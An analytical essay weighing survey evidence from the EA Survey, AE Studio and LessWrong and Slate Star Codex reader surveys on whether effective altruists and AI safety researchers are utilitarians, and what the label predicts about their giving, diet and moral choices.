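# How utilitarian are effective altruists and AI safety researchers? The survey evidence

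## The charge of utilitarianism and what a survey can test

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then acts on the conclusions. Its name dates from December 2011, when seventeen people chose a name for a new organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement first drew notice for giving to charities that fight malaria and other burdens of poverty. Part of the movement later turned to dangers that could end human civilisation, with advanced AI among its main concerns, and EA donors became important funders of AI safety research.

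Jeremy Bentham introduced utilitarianism in the eighteenth century. In its classical form, it is the view that people should always do whatever produces the most total well-being, counting each person's equally. Critics have long argued that effective altruism, and the concern about AI that developed alongside it, are utilitarianism under another name. Since 2009, surveys have asked people in and around these communities which moral theory they favour. How well the answers can test this criticism depends on exactly what the critics are claiming.

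### The critics and the reply

The philosopher Alice Crary has made the charge most fully, against longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. This view is common among effective altruists who work on AI. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) writes that longtermists profess uncertainty about which moral theory is correct but "still incline toward" utilitarian ones. They also hold that any extra person makes the world better, so long as that person's life goes well enough. Together, these views imply that a long future with trillions of flourishing people would be vastly better than one in which humanity goes extinct within a few millennia. Cutting the risk of extinction by a fraction of a percentage point then outweighs nearly everything else, and longtermists put rogue AI ahead of climate change because they think it is more likely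 to kill everyone. Crary thinks this calculation assumes a detached standpoint from which to measure well-being, and that no one taking such a standpoint can tell right action from wrong. Without that standpoint, she says, the longtermists' moral mathematics "simply falls apart".

The historian Émile Torres concedes more, granting in a 2023 interview with Current Affairs, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, that an effective altruist need not be a utilitarian. But Torres said the argument for putting extinction ahead of global poverty rests on the contentious view that it would be an awful catastrophe if all those future people were never born. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a more recent position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, applies the complaint directly to AI policy. It argues that expected-value calculations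 about AI catastrophe look neutral but give utilitarian thinking "dominance" over approaches based on rights. It also concedes that one can care about future people without any of this reasoning.

The best-known reply comes from William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) defines effective altruism as two projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. A project makes no claim about what anyone is obliged to do, so people with very different moral views can join it. MacAskill then lists ways in which effective altruism differs from utilitarianism. It does not say that people must sacrifice their own interests whenever others would gain more, and it does not permit every means to a good end. It also does not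 equate the good with the sum of well-being, so someone who cares about equality, or gives priority to the worst off, can take part.

This reply is sound but limited, because MacAskill designed the definition partly so that many moral views could endorse it. He describes the work as engineering, and he also wanted the concept to match the movement's practice. A critic can accept the definition and still ask what the people who use it believe. Crary more or less does this in her earlier *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021). She is willing to set aside whether an effective altruist must be a consequentialist, and attacks the outlook she finds in the movement's institutions. Some insiders also describe the movement differently from MacAskill. The blog post *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism* notes that MacAskill and his co-founder Toby Ord do not identify as utilitarians, but holds that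 effective altruism gives care for others far more weight than the other sources of moral feeling.

### Three claims in one

Critics and defenders often talk past each other here, because "EA is utilitarian" can mean at least three things.

- **Composition:** most people in the field are utilitarians.
- **Cause:** their utilitarianism leads them to worry about AI.
- **Dependence:** the case for worrying about AI fails without utilitarian premises.

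The campaign against the slave trade shows that composition and cause can hold without dependence. Nine of the twelve founders of the London committee against the trade, set up in 1787, were Quakers, so composition held. Their faith had a lot to do with why they were there, so cause very likely held too. But dependence was false, because the case against the slave trade needs no Quaker premise and an atheist could find it compelling.

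The philosopher Jeff McMahan sees "no essential dependence" of effective altruism on utilitarianism. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), he writes that critics understandably assume there is one, since "many or even most" effective altruists call themselves utilitarians. But he points to the earliest argument of Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose work inspired the movement. Singer starts with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees, whatever theory they hold, that a passer-by should wade in and ruin a good suit, and Singer asks why a child dying far away should be different.

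Conversely, people who don't call themselves utilitarians may still rely on an argument that only works if utilitarianism is true. A survey that found few utilitarians would therefore not show that Crary's objection to longtermism fails.

How much concern about AI catastrophe depends on utilitarianism is largely a matter of how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Torres separates two reasons a utilitarian has for dreading human extinction: eight billion people would die, and all the generations after them would never exist. Anyone can accept the first reason. If AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone alive, that comes to 800 million deaths on average, which is alarming without any theory about future people. If the chance is one in a billion, the average is eight deaths, and AI could outrank malaria as a priority only if we count the trillions of people who might never be born.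 Even then, the argument relies on a premise about population, which is not quite the same thing as utilitarianism. A utilitarian who cares about average well-being can reject that premise, and a non-utilitarian can accept it. Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* makes a related point about one of longtermism's founding texts, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four. Bostrom's sentence opened with the words "For standard utilitarians", which Torres left out.

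A survey tests composition directly by asking people which moral theory they favour and counting the answers. But the test is only as good as the respondents' understanding of the terms. MacAskill describes one respondent who took utilitarianism to mean any moral theory that a utility function can represent, which is a much broader category than Bentham's theory.

Causation is harder to test. A survey can show that utilitarians rate AI as a more urgent problem than other respondents do, but that result has several possible explanations. Utilitarianism might lead people to worry about AI, or a taste for numbers and abstract argument might lead them to both. People might also join these communities already worried about AI and then adopt the utilitarian label from the people they meet. One round of answers can't show which explanation is right, but it would help to ask respondents which came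 first and to survey them again over several years.

A survey cannot show whether an argument depends on utilitarianism. An argument depends on it if the conclusion does not follow without a utilitarian premise, regardless of how many people who accept the conclusion are utilitarians.

### The theories on the tracks

The surveys give respondents a short list of moral theories, and the trolley problem is enough to tell them apart. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path, which kills the stranger but saves the five.

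*Consequentialism* is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. In both versions one person dies instead of five, so, if nothing else is at stake, a consequentialist will pull the switch and push the stranger. *Deontology* is the view that duties or rights require or forbid some acts, even when breaking them would bring better results. Many deontologists allow the switch and forbid the push, on the ground that pushing uses the stranger's body as a tool, while the person on the side track dies as a side effect. *Virtue ethics* is the view that ethics is first about having good character and acting as a person of good character would. It has no formula for either version, so its adherents ask what a kind, just and brave person would do. They may well think that someone who could push a stranger without a qualm lacks something a good person would have.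 On this view benevolence is a virtue, but it does not overrule the others, such as giving people what they are owed.

*Utilitarianism* is the form of consequentialism that counts only well-being, adds it up across everyone and weighs each person's equally. Other forms change at least one of these parts. Suppose the five ignored a warning sign and the one on the side track did not. A consequentialist who thinks fairness is good in itself, apart from its effect on well-being, could judge that diverting the trolley makes the outcome worse. That view still judges only outcomes, but it isn't utilitarian. Some forms of consequentialism also allow partiality, so a parent may give extra weight to their own child on the side track.

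Views of this kind are common among people who study ethics. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, asked 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy which view came closest to their own. Thirty-six chose some kind of consequentialism, and 19 of those chose a utilitarian kind. A survey that offers "consequentialism" as a single option cannot show how many of the people who choose it are utilitarians.

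### Two attitudes under one word

Psychologists long used trolley cases to measure how utilitarian people are. Anyone willing to push a stranger in front of the trolley to save several others counted as giving the utilitarian answer. Many studies linked those answers to psychopathic traits, which is odd for a doctrine that requires concern for everybody. Kahane and colleagues argue that the dilemmas measured only half of utilitarianism. A utilitarian departs from ordinary morality in two ways, by caring about strangers as much as family and by being willing to harm an innocent person when that does more good overall. They call these *impartial beneficence* and *instrumental harm*.

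Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures the two separately. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence. One of these is that it is morally wrong to keep money one does not really need when effective causes could put it to good use. The other four concern instrumental harm. One of these is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this would yield the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

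Among the general public, the two attitudes are only weakly related. The correlation was 0.04 among 960 people recruited online, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. In a second group of 282 it was 0.14, so scores on one part accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. People who felt more empathy, identified with all of humanity or cared about future generations scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. The two attitudes are not entirely separate, since people high in impartial beneficence were also somewhat more forgiving of the push from the footbridge. Very few respondents looked utilitarian overall, with about one in twenty averaging 5 or more on the whole scale.

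Among the 81 moral philosophers the correlation was 0.75, probably because people who have studied the theory see that both attitudes follow from it and accept or reject them together. The figure may be inflated, though, because Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited from institutes that lean towards utilitarianism, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, and from others that oppose it. A sample drawn from both ends tends to show a stronger correlation than one drawn from the whole range.

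This matters for the charge because the critics' worst fear is about instrumental harm. Crary writes that the longtermist calculation would justify "almost any means", including the deaths of millions in the near term. MacAskill answers that the movement has a strong norm against reasoning that the end justifies the means. If a respondent chooses "utilitarian" because it is the option that says everyone counts, that answer does not establish whether they accept harming some people to help others. Effective altruists who choose the label probably hold both attitudes if they resemble the philosophers, but if they resemble the public, they may believe only that everyone counts.

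### Who answers the surveys

The surveys reach three overlapping communities: effective altruists, readers of LessWrong and readers of Slate Star Codex. Effective altruists have a recurring poll, the EA Survey. LessWrong is a discussion forum about human rationality that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, after helping to start one of the first organisations to work on the risks of advanced AI. The forum became a main venue for that work. Slate Star Codex was the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who came from the LessWrong community and wrote for a wider audience. Many AI safety researchers came to the subject through these communities, but most members do not work on AI. In 2017, by MacAskill's figures, 16 per cent of EA Survey respondents named AI as a top priority and 41 per cent named extreme poverty; the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder,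 spent 15 per cent of its money that year on AI risk. A survey of effective altruists or LessWrong readers is therefore indirect evidence about AI safety researchers.

Nearly all these surveys also rely on an *opt-in sample*, meaning respondents who chose to answer a public invitation, so nobody knows how well they represent the whole group. Anyone could take the 2017 EA Survey, and MacAskill calls its statistics "suggestive but not definitive" for that reason. A large number of replies does not fix this. If half of a movement of 10,000 people were utilitarians, and 30 per cent of the utilitarians but only 15 per cent of the rest filled in the form, the survey would collect 2,250 answers, two thirds of them from utilitarians.

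## What effective altruists and alignment researchers report

The EA Survey has included questions about moral views on and off since 2014. More than two thirds of respondents chose consequentialism in every year for which the organisers published figures. It is harder to say how many of them are utilitarians, because the organisers kept changing the list of answers.

### The question from 2014 to 2019

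*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, counted 560 consequentialists among 813 people who accepted the description "effective altruist", however loosely. People who discussed the survey online quoted the option these respondents chose as "Consequentialist/utilitarian (or think that this covers the most important considerations)", which covers utilitarians, consequentialists who reject utilitarianism, and people who merely think that consequences matter most. One person who looked at the form objected to this grouping, saying they were a consequentialist but probably not a utilitarian, and that this difference was among their main disagreements with the movement. An organiser replied that the team had kept the question short because it thought only a small group of effective altruists would have substantive ethical opinions.

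The next survey, .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, covered 2,352 effective altruists, nearly three times as many as the year before, and separated utilitarian from non-utilitarian consequentialism. Gertsch (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, reports that 56 per cent chose the utilitarian kind and 13 per cent the non-utilitarian kind. The combined 69 per cent was the same as in 2014, and about four in five of these consequentialists were utilitarians. Gertsch found no noticeable change in 2017.

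Whetstone (2018), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, described the diets, politics and relationships of 2,607 effective altruists but gave no figure for their moral views. A reader asked whether the survey had included a question about moral philosophy, but nobody answered.

Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* surveyed 2,987 people and kept the 2,513 who said that they subscribed to the basic ideas of effective altruism, that the label fitted them at least loosely, and that they were answering sincerely. Of these, 80.7 per cent identified with consequentialism, "especially utilitarian consequentialism". Men, who made up 71 per cent of the sample, leaned towards consequentialism more strongly than women did.

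The charge against the movement depends on how many of the 80.7 per cent who are consequentialists are utilitarians. Panickssery reports in *Just say no to utilitarianism* that 70 per cent of respondents were utilitarians, but notes that the exact question is unclear. The figure is second-hand and comes from a critic of utilitarianism, but it is plausible. It would make about 87 per cent of the consequentialists utilitarians, compared with 81 per cent in 2015.

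| Year | Effective altruists in the sample | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | Consequentialism and utilitarianism as one option; deontology; virtue ethics; other | 69% consequentialist, 5% virtue ethics, 2% deontology, 20% other, 4% blank |
| 2015 | 2,352 | Utilitarian consequentialism; non-utilitarian consequentialism; deontology; virtue ethics; no opinion or not familiar with the terms | 56% utilitarian, 13% other consequentialist, 5% virtue ethics, 3% deontology, 22% no opinion or not familiar |
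| 2017 | 1,837 | Apparently as in 2015 | No noticeable change from 2015 |
| 2018 | 2,607 | Unclear whether the survey had a question | No figure in the demographic report |
| 2019 | 2,513 | Four preset answers | 80.7% consequentialist; 70% utilitarian, according to Panickssery |

The sample sizes are upper limits, since people could skip questions. In 2017, for instance, only 1,080 of the 1,837 gave their gender.

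A member of the survey team later listed moral theory among the subjects it had "previously asked about", which suggests that the team had dropped the question from the main survey by then. Space on the survey is limited, and the team now asks even about religion, politics and diet only every other year. The list also included population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Answers about population ethics would bear more directly on Crary's and Torres's objections to longtermism than a moral label does.

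### How solid is the majority?

The rise in the consequentialist share from 69 to 81 per cent probably reflects a change in the survey's answer options more than a change in views. In 2015, respondents without a view could say so, and 22 per cent did. In 2019 they chose from four preset answers, which were probably the two kinds of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. If so, anyone without a view had to pick a theory or skip the question. Excluding the undecided from the 2015 figures as well raises that year's consequentialist share to nearly 90 per cent, so on that reading the share fell by 2019.

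A more serious objection is that many effective altruists have no moral theory. One commenter on the early results suspected that people who judge case by case, or who don't know what the terms imply, had ticked consequentialism because they had heard of it. The 2015 survey is the best check on this, and it only partly supports the objection. About 77 per cent of respondents named a theory, and 56 per cent named utilitarianism, even though they could easily have avoided naming one.

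Respondents who misunderstand a term won't know to tick "not familiar". When a reader of the 2019 results asked what the four answers meant, the organisers declined to say how respondents had defined them. In the discussion of the earlier survey, a researcher who had worked on about five surveys of moral commitments said that people in in-depth interviews moved happily between seemingly incompatible positions from one sentence to the next, which a ticked box would not show.

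Rethink Charity warns that its methods favour people who follow media outlets associated with the movement, and this bias could create a false majority. If the movement were evenly split between utilitarians and everyone else, utilitarians would need to be only 1.3 times as likely to respond to produce the 56 per cent of 2015, which could easily happen. They would need to be 2.3 times as likely to respond to produce 70 per cent. Consequentialists would need to be more than four times as likely to respond as other people to turn an even split into 80.7 per cent. The consequentialist majority is therefore much less likely than the utilitarian one to be a result of who responded.

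The 2014 survey's organisers tracked the link each person had followed, which gives some idea of how much recruitment affects the results. Consequentialists made up 72 per cent of those who came through LessWrong, 71 per cent of those who came through the movement's main Facebook group, and 63 per cent of those the organisers had contacted personally. Any weighting of these three channels therefore gives a figure between 63 and 72 per cent. The comparison doesn't cover people whom no channel reached, such as members of student groups who never read the forums.

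Hurford and colleagues also messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group, offering a chance to win $250. Twenty-eight replied, and 93 per cent of them were consequentialists, a higher share than among the volunteers from the same group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 28 were hardly a random sample, since 86 per cent of those invited did not reply. Taken at face value, the result would mean that the main survey had too few consequentialists, which the organisers thought "doesn't seem right at all".

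### A finer question put to insiders

The 2019 report on moral views did not separate casual supporters of effective altruism from the people who run its institutions, whose views matter more to critics of those institutions. A reader asked for an analysis restricted to the movement's core. A small anonymous survey of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, taken at a strategy retreat, comes closest to one. Of about 40 staff, 31 took part, and 30 answered a question about their approach to morality. They could choose up to two descriptions from a list that included "deontological" and "I don't really have one".

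Ten of the 30 respondents said they were very consequentialist, and seven of those chose no other answer. Thirteen said they leaned consequentialist for decisions like what their project should work on but had "a more mundane approach to daily life". Nine described a mix of consequentialism and other things. "Big fan of moral uncertainty" was one of the two most popular answers. Moral uncertainty here means being unsure which moral theory is right and giving some weight to several.

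The survey's author wrote it in a hurry and regretted how some questions turned out. The exact counts therefore deserve little weight, but the pattern is still informative. Most of these people would presumably have chosen consequentialism on a form like the one from 2019, and so would have seemed to share one view. Given finer options, only a third call themselves very consequentialist. Many of the rest use consequentialist reasoning to choose between projects at work, and something closer to ordinary morality at home.

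These responses give MacAskill some support but are a weaker reply to Crary, because many of them fit her picture of people who profess moral uncertainty and still lean utilitarian. Her objection also concerns how the movement uses its money and influence, and that is where these staff say they lean consequentialist.

None of these surveys shows whether the respondents accept impartial beneficence, instrumental harm or both. A contributor to the discussion of *Personality traits associated with being involved in EA* predicted that the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale would capture some of what distinguishes effective altruists, but gave no scores. The same contributor reported that the 2018 EA Survey had tested empathic concern, the tendency to feel for people in trouble, and that "nothing jumped out". Effective altruists may differ from other people less in empathic concern than in what they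 think they should do for people in trouble.

### Moral views and the priority of AI

If utilitarianism leads people to worry about AI, utilitarians should give AI risk a higher priority than other effective altruists do. In 2014, Hurford and colleagues planned to test whether moral philosophy and several other personal characteristics influenced which causes people supported. They published the plan before the analysis, but abandoned it because respondents could tick several causes at once, which made the statistical models hard to build.

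Later analyses contain a good deal of evidence about who prioritises AI risk but little about whether this is related to moral theory. In its companion report on causes in 2019, Rethink Charity found more support for prioritising AI risk among highly engaged respondents than among less engaged ones, and among men than among women. Members of LessWrong had 2.5 times the odds of non-members of making it a top priority, holding the other factors in the model constant. But the models for individual causes explained at most 11 per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

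The 2019 findings that men lean towards consequentialism and towards AI risk do not show that consequentialism explains the interest in AI. Gender could make the two go together across the sample even if consequentialists cared no more about AI than other people of the same gender. Testing the explanation would require comparing utilitarians and non-utilitarians of the same gender, with similar engagement and a similar history in the movement.

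The 2022 EA Survey came a little closer by asking about ideas instead of theories. Support for longtermist causes over nearer-term ones went with agreement on four statements:

- the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good;
- interventions with a low probability of success and a high impact are acceptable;
- it is right to be roughly neutral about risk, even if that raises the odds of having no impact at all;
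- most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds.

The average of a person's four answers correlated at 0.55 with their preference for longtermist causes, which accounts for 30 per cent of the variation. Part of this correlation is built in, since people who say that the long-term future matters most are almost bound to favour longtermist causes. Agreement with the four ideas also correlated much more strongly with support for work on AI risk than with support for preventing pandemics or nuclear war. This hints that the case for AI risk work, as effective altruists understand it, depends more heavily on these ideas than the case for preventing other catastrophes.

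The answers also suggest that people who call themselves utilitarians accept less of the theory than one might expect. A utilitarian who maximises expected well-being should be risk-neutral, valuing a one in a thousand chance of saving a thousand lives as much as saving one life for certain. But only 37 per cent of respondents endorsed being roughly risk-neutral, and 41 per cent disagreed. Unless the share of utilitarians had fallen sharply since 2019, many people who accept the label must reject risk neutrality, a standard consequence of the theory.

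### AE Studio's surveys and the argument over longtermism

AE Studio, an organisation that promotes neglected approaches to alignment, ran two surveys in 2024. One was for alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and drew about 125 responses. The other was for effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, and drew about 250. Nearly all respondents came through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent. Both samples were opt-in, but the alignment sample included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR, and 18 per cent of that sample said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

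The effective altruists favoured longtermism less than they expected one another to. They rated global health, animal welfare and effective giving as more promising than AI risk, but predicted that the community would rank AI risk and other existential risks highest. About 30 per cent thought the movement's shift towards longtermist causes was a good thing, and about 35 per cent did not. When AE Studio asked whether those causes should be the movement's main focus, about 25 per cent said yes and 45 per cent said no.

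In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, David Moss, who works on the EA Survey at the research group Rethink Priorities, disputed its account of which causes effective altruists favour. In the EA Survey's larger samples, global poverty ranked only slightly ahead of AI risk overall, and animal welfare ranked well behind both. Moss argued that the average obscures a split between the most engaged effective altruists, who favour longtermist causes, and the less engaged, who favour nearer-term ones. AE Studio replied that its own respondents were highly engaged, since each spent more than five hours a week on a cause. Moss then gave results for more than 500 employees of EA organisations and about 800 people doing direct work. Both groups put AI risk and the prevention of engineered or natural pandemics first.

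The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, and a respondent could call all of them very promising. The EA Survey asked how much priority each should have, which encourages people to choose between them. AE Studio accepted that Moss's figures were the better guide to priorities. AE Studio also sent technical alignment researchers to a separate survey, which removed many of the effective altruists who care most about AI from its sample and biased the result against AI. Moss has the stronger evidence about the movement's most engaged members.

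Both sets of data show that the movement is divided. In the 2022 EA Survey, 46 per cent accepted the statement that the long-term future is the most important consideration and 37 per cent rejected it, with answers clustered at the two ends of the scale. If 70 per cent of that sample were utilitarians, the share Panickssery reports for 2019, then at least about a third of the utilitarians (24 per cent of the sample) did not accept this longtermist statement.

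### What is known about alignment researchers

AE Studio also gave both groups an updated version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which tests what matters to people when they judge right and wrong, and scored their answers on traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Both groups placed little value on tradition. Effective altruists valued compassion significantly more than alignment researchers did. Liberty scores varied widely in both groups, though researchers tended towards it and effective altruists away from it.

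These scales do not measure whether anyone accepts a moral theory. Utilitarians have reason to value compassion, but virtue ethicists count it as a virtue and many deontologists are compassionate too. A high score for liberty might come from someone who thinks rights forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, or from a utilitarian who thinks free people are happier.

The results show that alignment researchers differ from effective altruists in how they weigh compassion and liberty, and in their politics. About 55 per cent of the researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 80 per cent of the effective altruists. Because the groups differ, it would be a mistake to apply the 80.7 per cent figure from the 2019 EA Survey to alignment researchers.

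The EA Survey asked about moral theory but did not report AI safety researchers' answers separately. AE Studio surveyed those researchers and reported their personalities, politics and moral concerns, but not which moral theory they favour. This is the main gap in the evidence bearing on the concern about AI. Researchers may be less utilitarian than effective altruists if the lower compassion scores reflect a weaker commitment to helping everyone equally, or more utilitarian if the scores reflect a cooler, more calculating style of thought.

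## What LessWrong and Slate Star Codex readers report, and what the label predicts

LessWrong has surveyed its readers on and off since 2009. In five of the surveys between 2011 and 2022, 60 to 64 per cent of respondents chose consequentialism. These surveys did not offer utilitarianism as an answer, so the share of utilitarians is at most this high and may be much lower.

In the 2012 survey, respondents who picked a moral theory also reported how much they gave to charity, whether they ate meat and how they would answer a notorious moral puzzle. We can therefore check whether the label predicts these other answers.

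### A steady three in five

| Year | Respondents | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics | Deontology | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166, of whom 128 gave a moral view | 73.4% | 3.9%, all write-ins | 11.7% | 10.9% did not believe in morality |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 62.4% | 13.9% | 4.5% | 13.3% did not believe in morality |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 62.0% | 14.0% | 4.2% | 18.1% other |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 64.1% | 12.0% | 4.7% | 16.9% other or no answer |
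| 2014 | 1,503 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% contractualism, 3.2% natural law, 15.9% other or no answer |
| 2022 | 186, of whom 180 gave a moral view | 61.7% | 14.4% | 5.6% | 18.3% other or no answer |

The 2009 figure stands out mainly because it counts only people who gave a moral view. The 94 consequentialists were 73 per cent of that group but 57 per cent of everyone who took the survey. That year's form offered two versions of consequentialism, the ordinary one and Yudkowsky's, and left out virtue ethics. Five people wrote in virtue ethics and objected to its omission. Many of the consequentialists complained that they did not know what Yudkowsky's version was.

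By 2011 the survey form was close to its later version, though *2011 Survey Results* still counts people who did not believe in morality as a separate group. In 2012 that group no longer appeared in the results, the "other" group grew, and the consequentialist share hardly changed.

The list of moral theories changed again in *2014 Survey Results*, which added natural law (moral rules follow from human nature) and contractualism (an act is wrong if it breaks principles that people could reasonably agree to). Together they drew 8.5 per cent, and the consequentialist share fell by four percentage points from the year before. The respondents were not all the same people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some people who tick "consequentialism" on a short list would prefer another theory on a longer one.

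*2022 Survey Results* also lists natural law, with 48 people and 3.2 per cent. This line is almost certainly left over from the 2014 results, which have identical numbers. In a sample of 180, 48 people would be 27 per cent, and the other four answers already add up to 180.

The consequentialist share stayed stable even though many of the respondents changed. More than half of the 2012 respondents had not taken the 2011 survey, and 72 per cent of those in 2022 had never taken one before. The proportion who gave AI as their field of work or study also rose, from about 3 per cent in 2014 to 18 per cent in 2022, with no visible effect on the share of consequentialists. However, the 2022 survey had only 186 respondents, against 3,083 in 2016, so its figure of 61.7 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points either way from sampling alone. All the surveys were also opt-in, so the same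 kind of reader may have volunteered each time.

LessWrong's share is well below the 80.7 per cent in the 2019 EA Survey, but the LessWrong survey made it easy to avoid naming a theory. The 2015 EA Survey did too, so its 69 per cent is the fairer comparison.

Effective altruism also does not account for all of the consequentialism on the forum. In 2013, 1,049 respondents were consequentialists and 468 called themselves effective altruists. Even if all 468 were consequentialists, at least 581 consequentialists, or 55 per cent, did not call themselves effective altruists.

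### Slate Star Codex and its successor

Slate Star Codex reached a much larger audience. Its *SSC Survey* (2014) took its moral philosophy question from LessWrong: "With which of these moral philosophies do you MOST identify?" It also included a question on whether respondents identified as effective altruists, so its data could show whether they differed from other readers in moral theory. Readers who had already taken that year's LessWrong survey did not need to take this one, which would have kept many of the blog's most committed rationalists out of the sample.

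Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), which had 5,500 participants, shows the answers on ethical views as a chart. Its written analysis covers optical illusions, antidepressants and the politics of the comment section, but not ethics. Participation rose to 8,171 in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2019* (2019). Alexander then moved to a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, and at least one of its surveys kept a question on moral views. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), which had 5,975 participants, discusses their views on shoplifting, architecture and Long COVID, but not on moral theory.

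The audiences overlap, since 88 of the 186 people in LessWrong's 2022 survey had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. But LessWrong's figure of three in five shouldn't be applied to the rest of the blog's readers, because someone who reads Alexander for the psychiatry may never have encountered the arguments that made LessWrong users consequentialist.

### Torture or dust specks

The 2012 LessWrong survey included a thought experiment by Yudkowsky about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for a vast number of people to each get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye for a moment.

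The number of people is 3^^^3, in a notation for numbers too large to write out. The number 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, or about 7.6 trillion. The number 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes. If a speck is bad at all, a utilitarian has to add the specks up. Suppose the torture is a trillion trillion times as bad as one speck. Then a trillion trillion specks would be as bad as the torture, and 3^^^3 specks would be far worse, so the utilitarian should choose the torture.

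A consequentialist who is not a utilitarian can refuse to choose the torture. On some views, no number of trivial irritations adds up to fifty years of agony, so the outcome with the specks is better. The question therefore tests whether people accept the utilitarian claim that harms to different people can be added up. It also comes close to testing whether they accept instrumental harm, although nobody here uses the victim as a means.

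Of all respondents, 37 per cent chose the specks, 22 per cent chose the torture, and the rest were unsure, did not understand the question or skipped it. Among the 636 people in the analysis, choice was associated with moral theory (chi-squared 39.31, p below 0.001), and consequentialists were more likely than others to choose torture. If moral theory and choice were unrelated, an association this strong would appear by chance in fewer than one survey in a thousand.

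There is a modest link, about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Slightly fewer than half of the consequentialists chose torture, but nearly all of them would have if they had been utilitarians who applied their theory consistently. Only 22 per cent of the whole sample gave the utilitarian answer, so at most 22 per cent can have been consequentialists who gave it. Some utilitarians no doubt couldn't bring themselves to choose torture, or distrusted arithmetic with a number they couldn't picture. But a good part of LessWrong's 62 per cent seems to have held something looser than Bentham's theory.

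The result doesn't show that respondents' moral theory determined their choice. Yudkowsky had argued for choosing torture, and many respondents would have known his answer before they gave theirs. Some may have become consequentialists because of the puzzle.

### Giving and eating

Peter Singer has used broadly utilitarian arguments to urge people to give far more to charity and to stop eating animals. If the label guides behaviour, readers who call themselves utilitarians should donate more and eat less meat than other readers.

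The first reader to check whether moral theory predicted behaviour in the 2012 data found that consequentialists gave the most money on average, but no difference between theories was statistically significant. Consequentialists gave 2.09 per cent of their income and everyone else gave 1.14 per cent, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = .069). A test across four groups found no link between moral theory and vegetarianism.

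A second reader reanalyzed the data with a different method and found more of a difference between groups. Many people donated nothing and a few donated thousands, so averages depend heavily on a handful of donors. Some of the groups were also tiny, with only about six vegetarian deontologists. The reanalysis combined all the non-consequentialists into one group and mostly counted how many people had done something, instead of averaging dollars.

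| In the 2012 survey | Consequentialists | Everyone else | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave anything to charity in the past year | 60.9% | 60.7% | .95 |
| Gave $1,000 or more | 12.5% | 7.7% | .01 |
| Vegetarian | 15.7% | 10.9% | .03 |
| Gave to anti-ageing charities | 2.8% | 0.6% | .02 |
| Gave to the Singularity Institute or CFAR | 15.1% | 5.6% | below .0001 |

Consequentialists were no more likely than others to donate, but they were more likely to donate a lot. Large donations matter more to the charities, since donors who gave $1,000 or more supplied 81 per cent of the money.

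Older and more religious people gave more, and the consequentialists were younger and less religious, which hides part of the difference in giving. Among people of the same age, a typical consequentialist gave about 1.6 times as much as a typical non-consequentialist ($27 against $17, counting those who gave nothing). Adjusting for income and religiosity as well raises the ratio to 1.9, though that calculation excludes the roughly one third of respondents who did not state their income. The second reader also doubted whether the calculation should adjust for religion. If people adopt atheism and consequentialism together, they may become less generous as they lose their religion, and adjusting for religion would leave out that loss and make consequentialism look better than it should.

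The difference in vegetarianism appeared only among men, at 15.2 per cent against 9.0. Among women the rates were 21.5 per cent against 22.2, but the comparison included only 106 women, too few to tell whether the sexes really differ.

These effects are small for such a demanding theory. Most consequentialists ate meat, and on average they gave away about 2 per cent of their incomes, far less than Singer's argument implies they should. Many of them were students, which explains some of the low giving but not the meat-eating.

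Calling oneself an effective altruist is associated with a bigger difference in giving. In the 2013 LessWrong survey, effective altruists gave 3.5 per cent of their income and other respondents gave 1 per cent. Astral Codex Ten, as quoted on the wiki page *SSC survey*, reports a similar split from an old survey of Slate Star Codex readers, in which 773 effective altruists gave 6 per cent and 3,118 others gave 1.5 per cent. Giving a lot is a reason to call oneself an effective altruist but not a consequentialist, so the bigger difference is partly a matter of definition.

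### Donations to AI risk work

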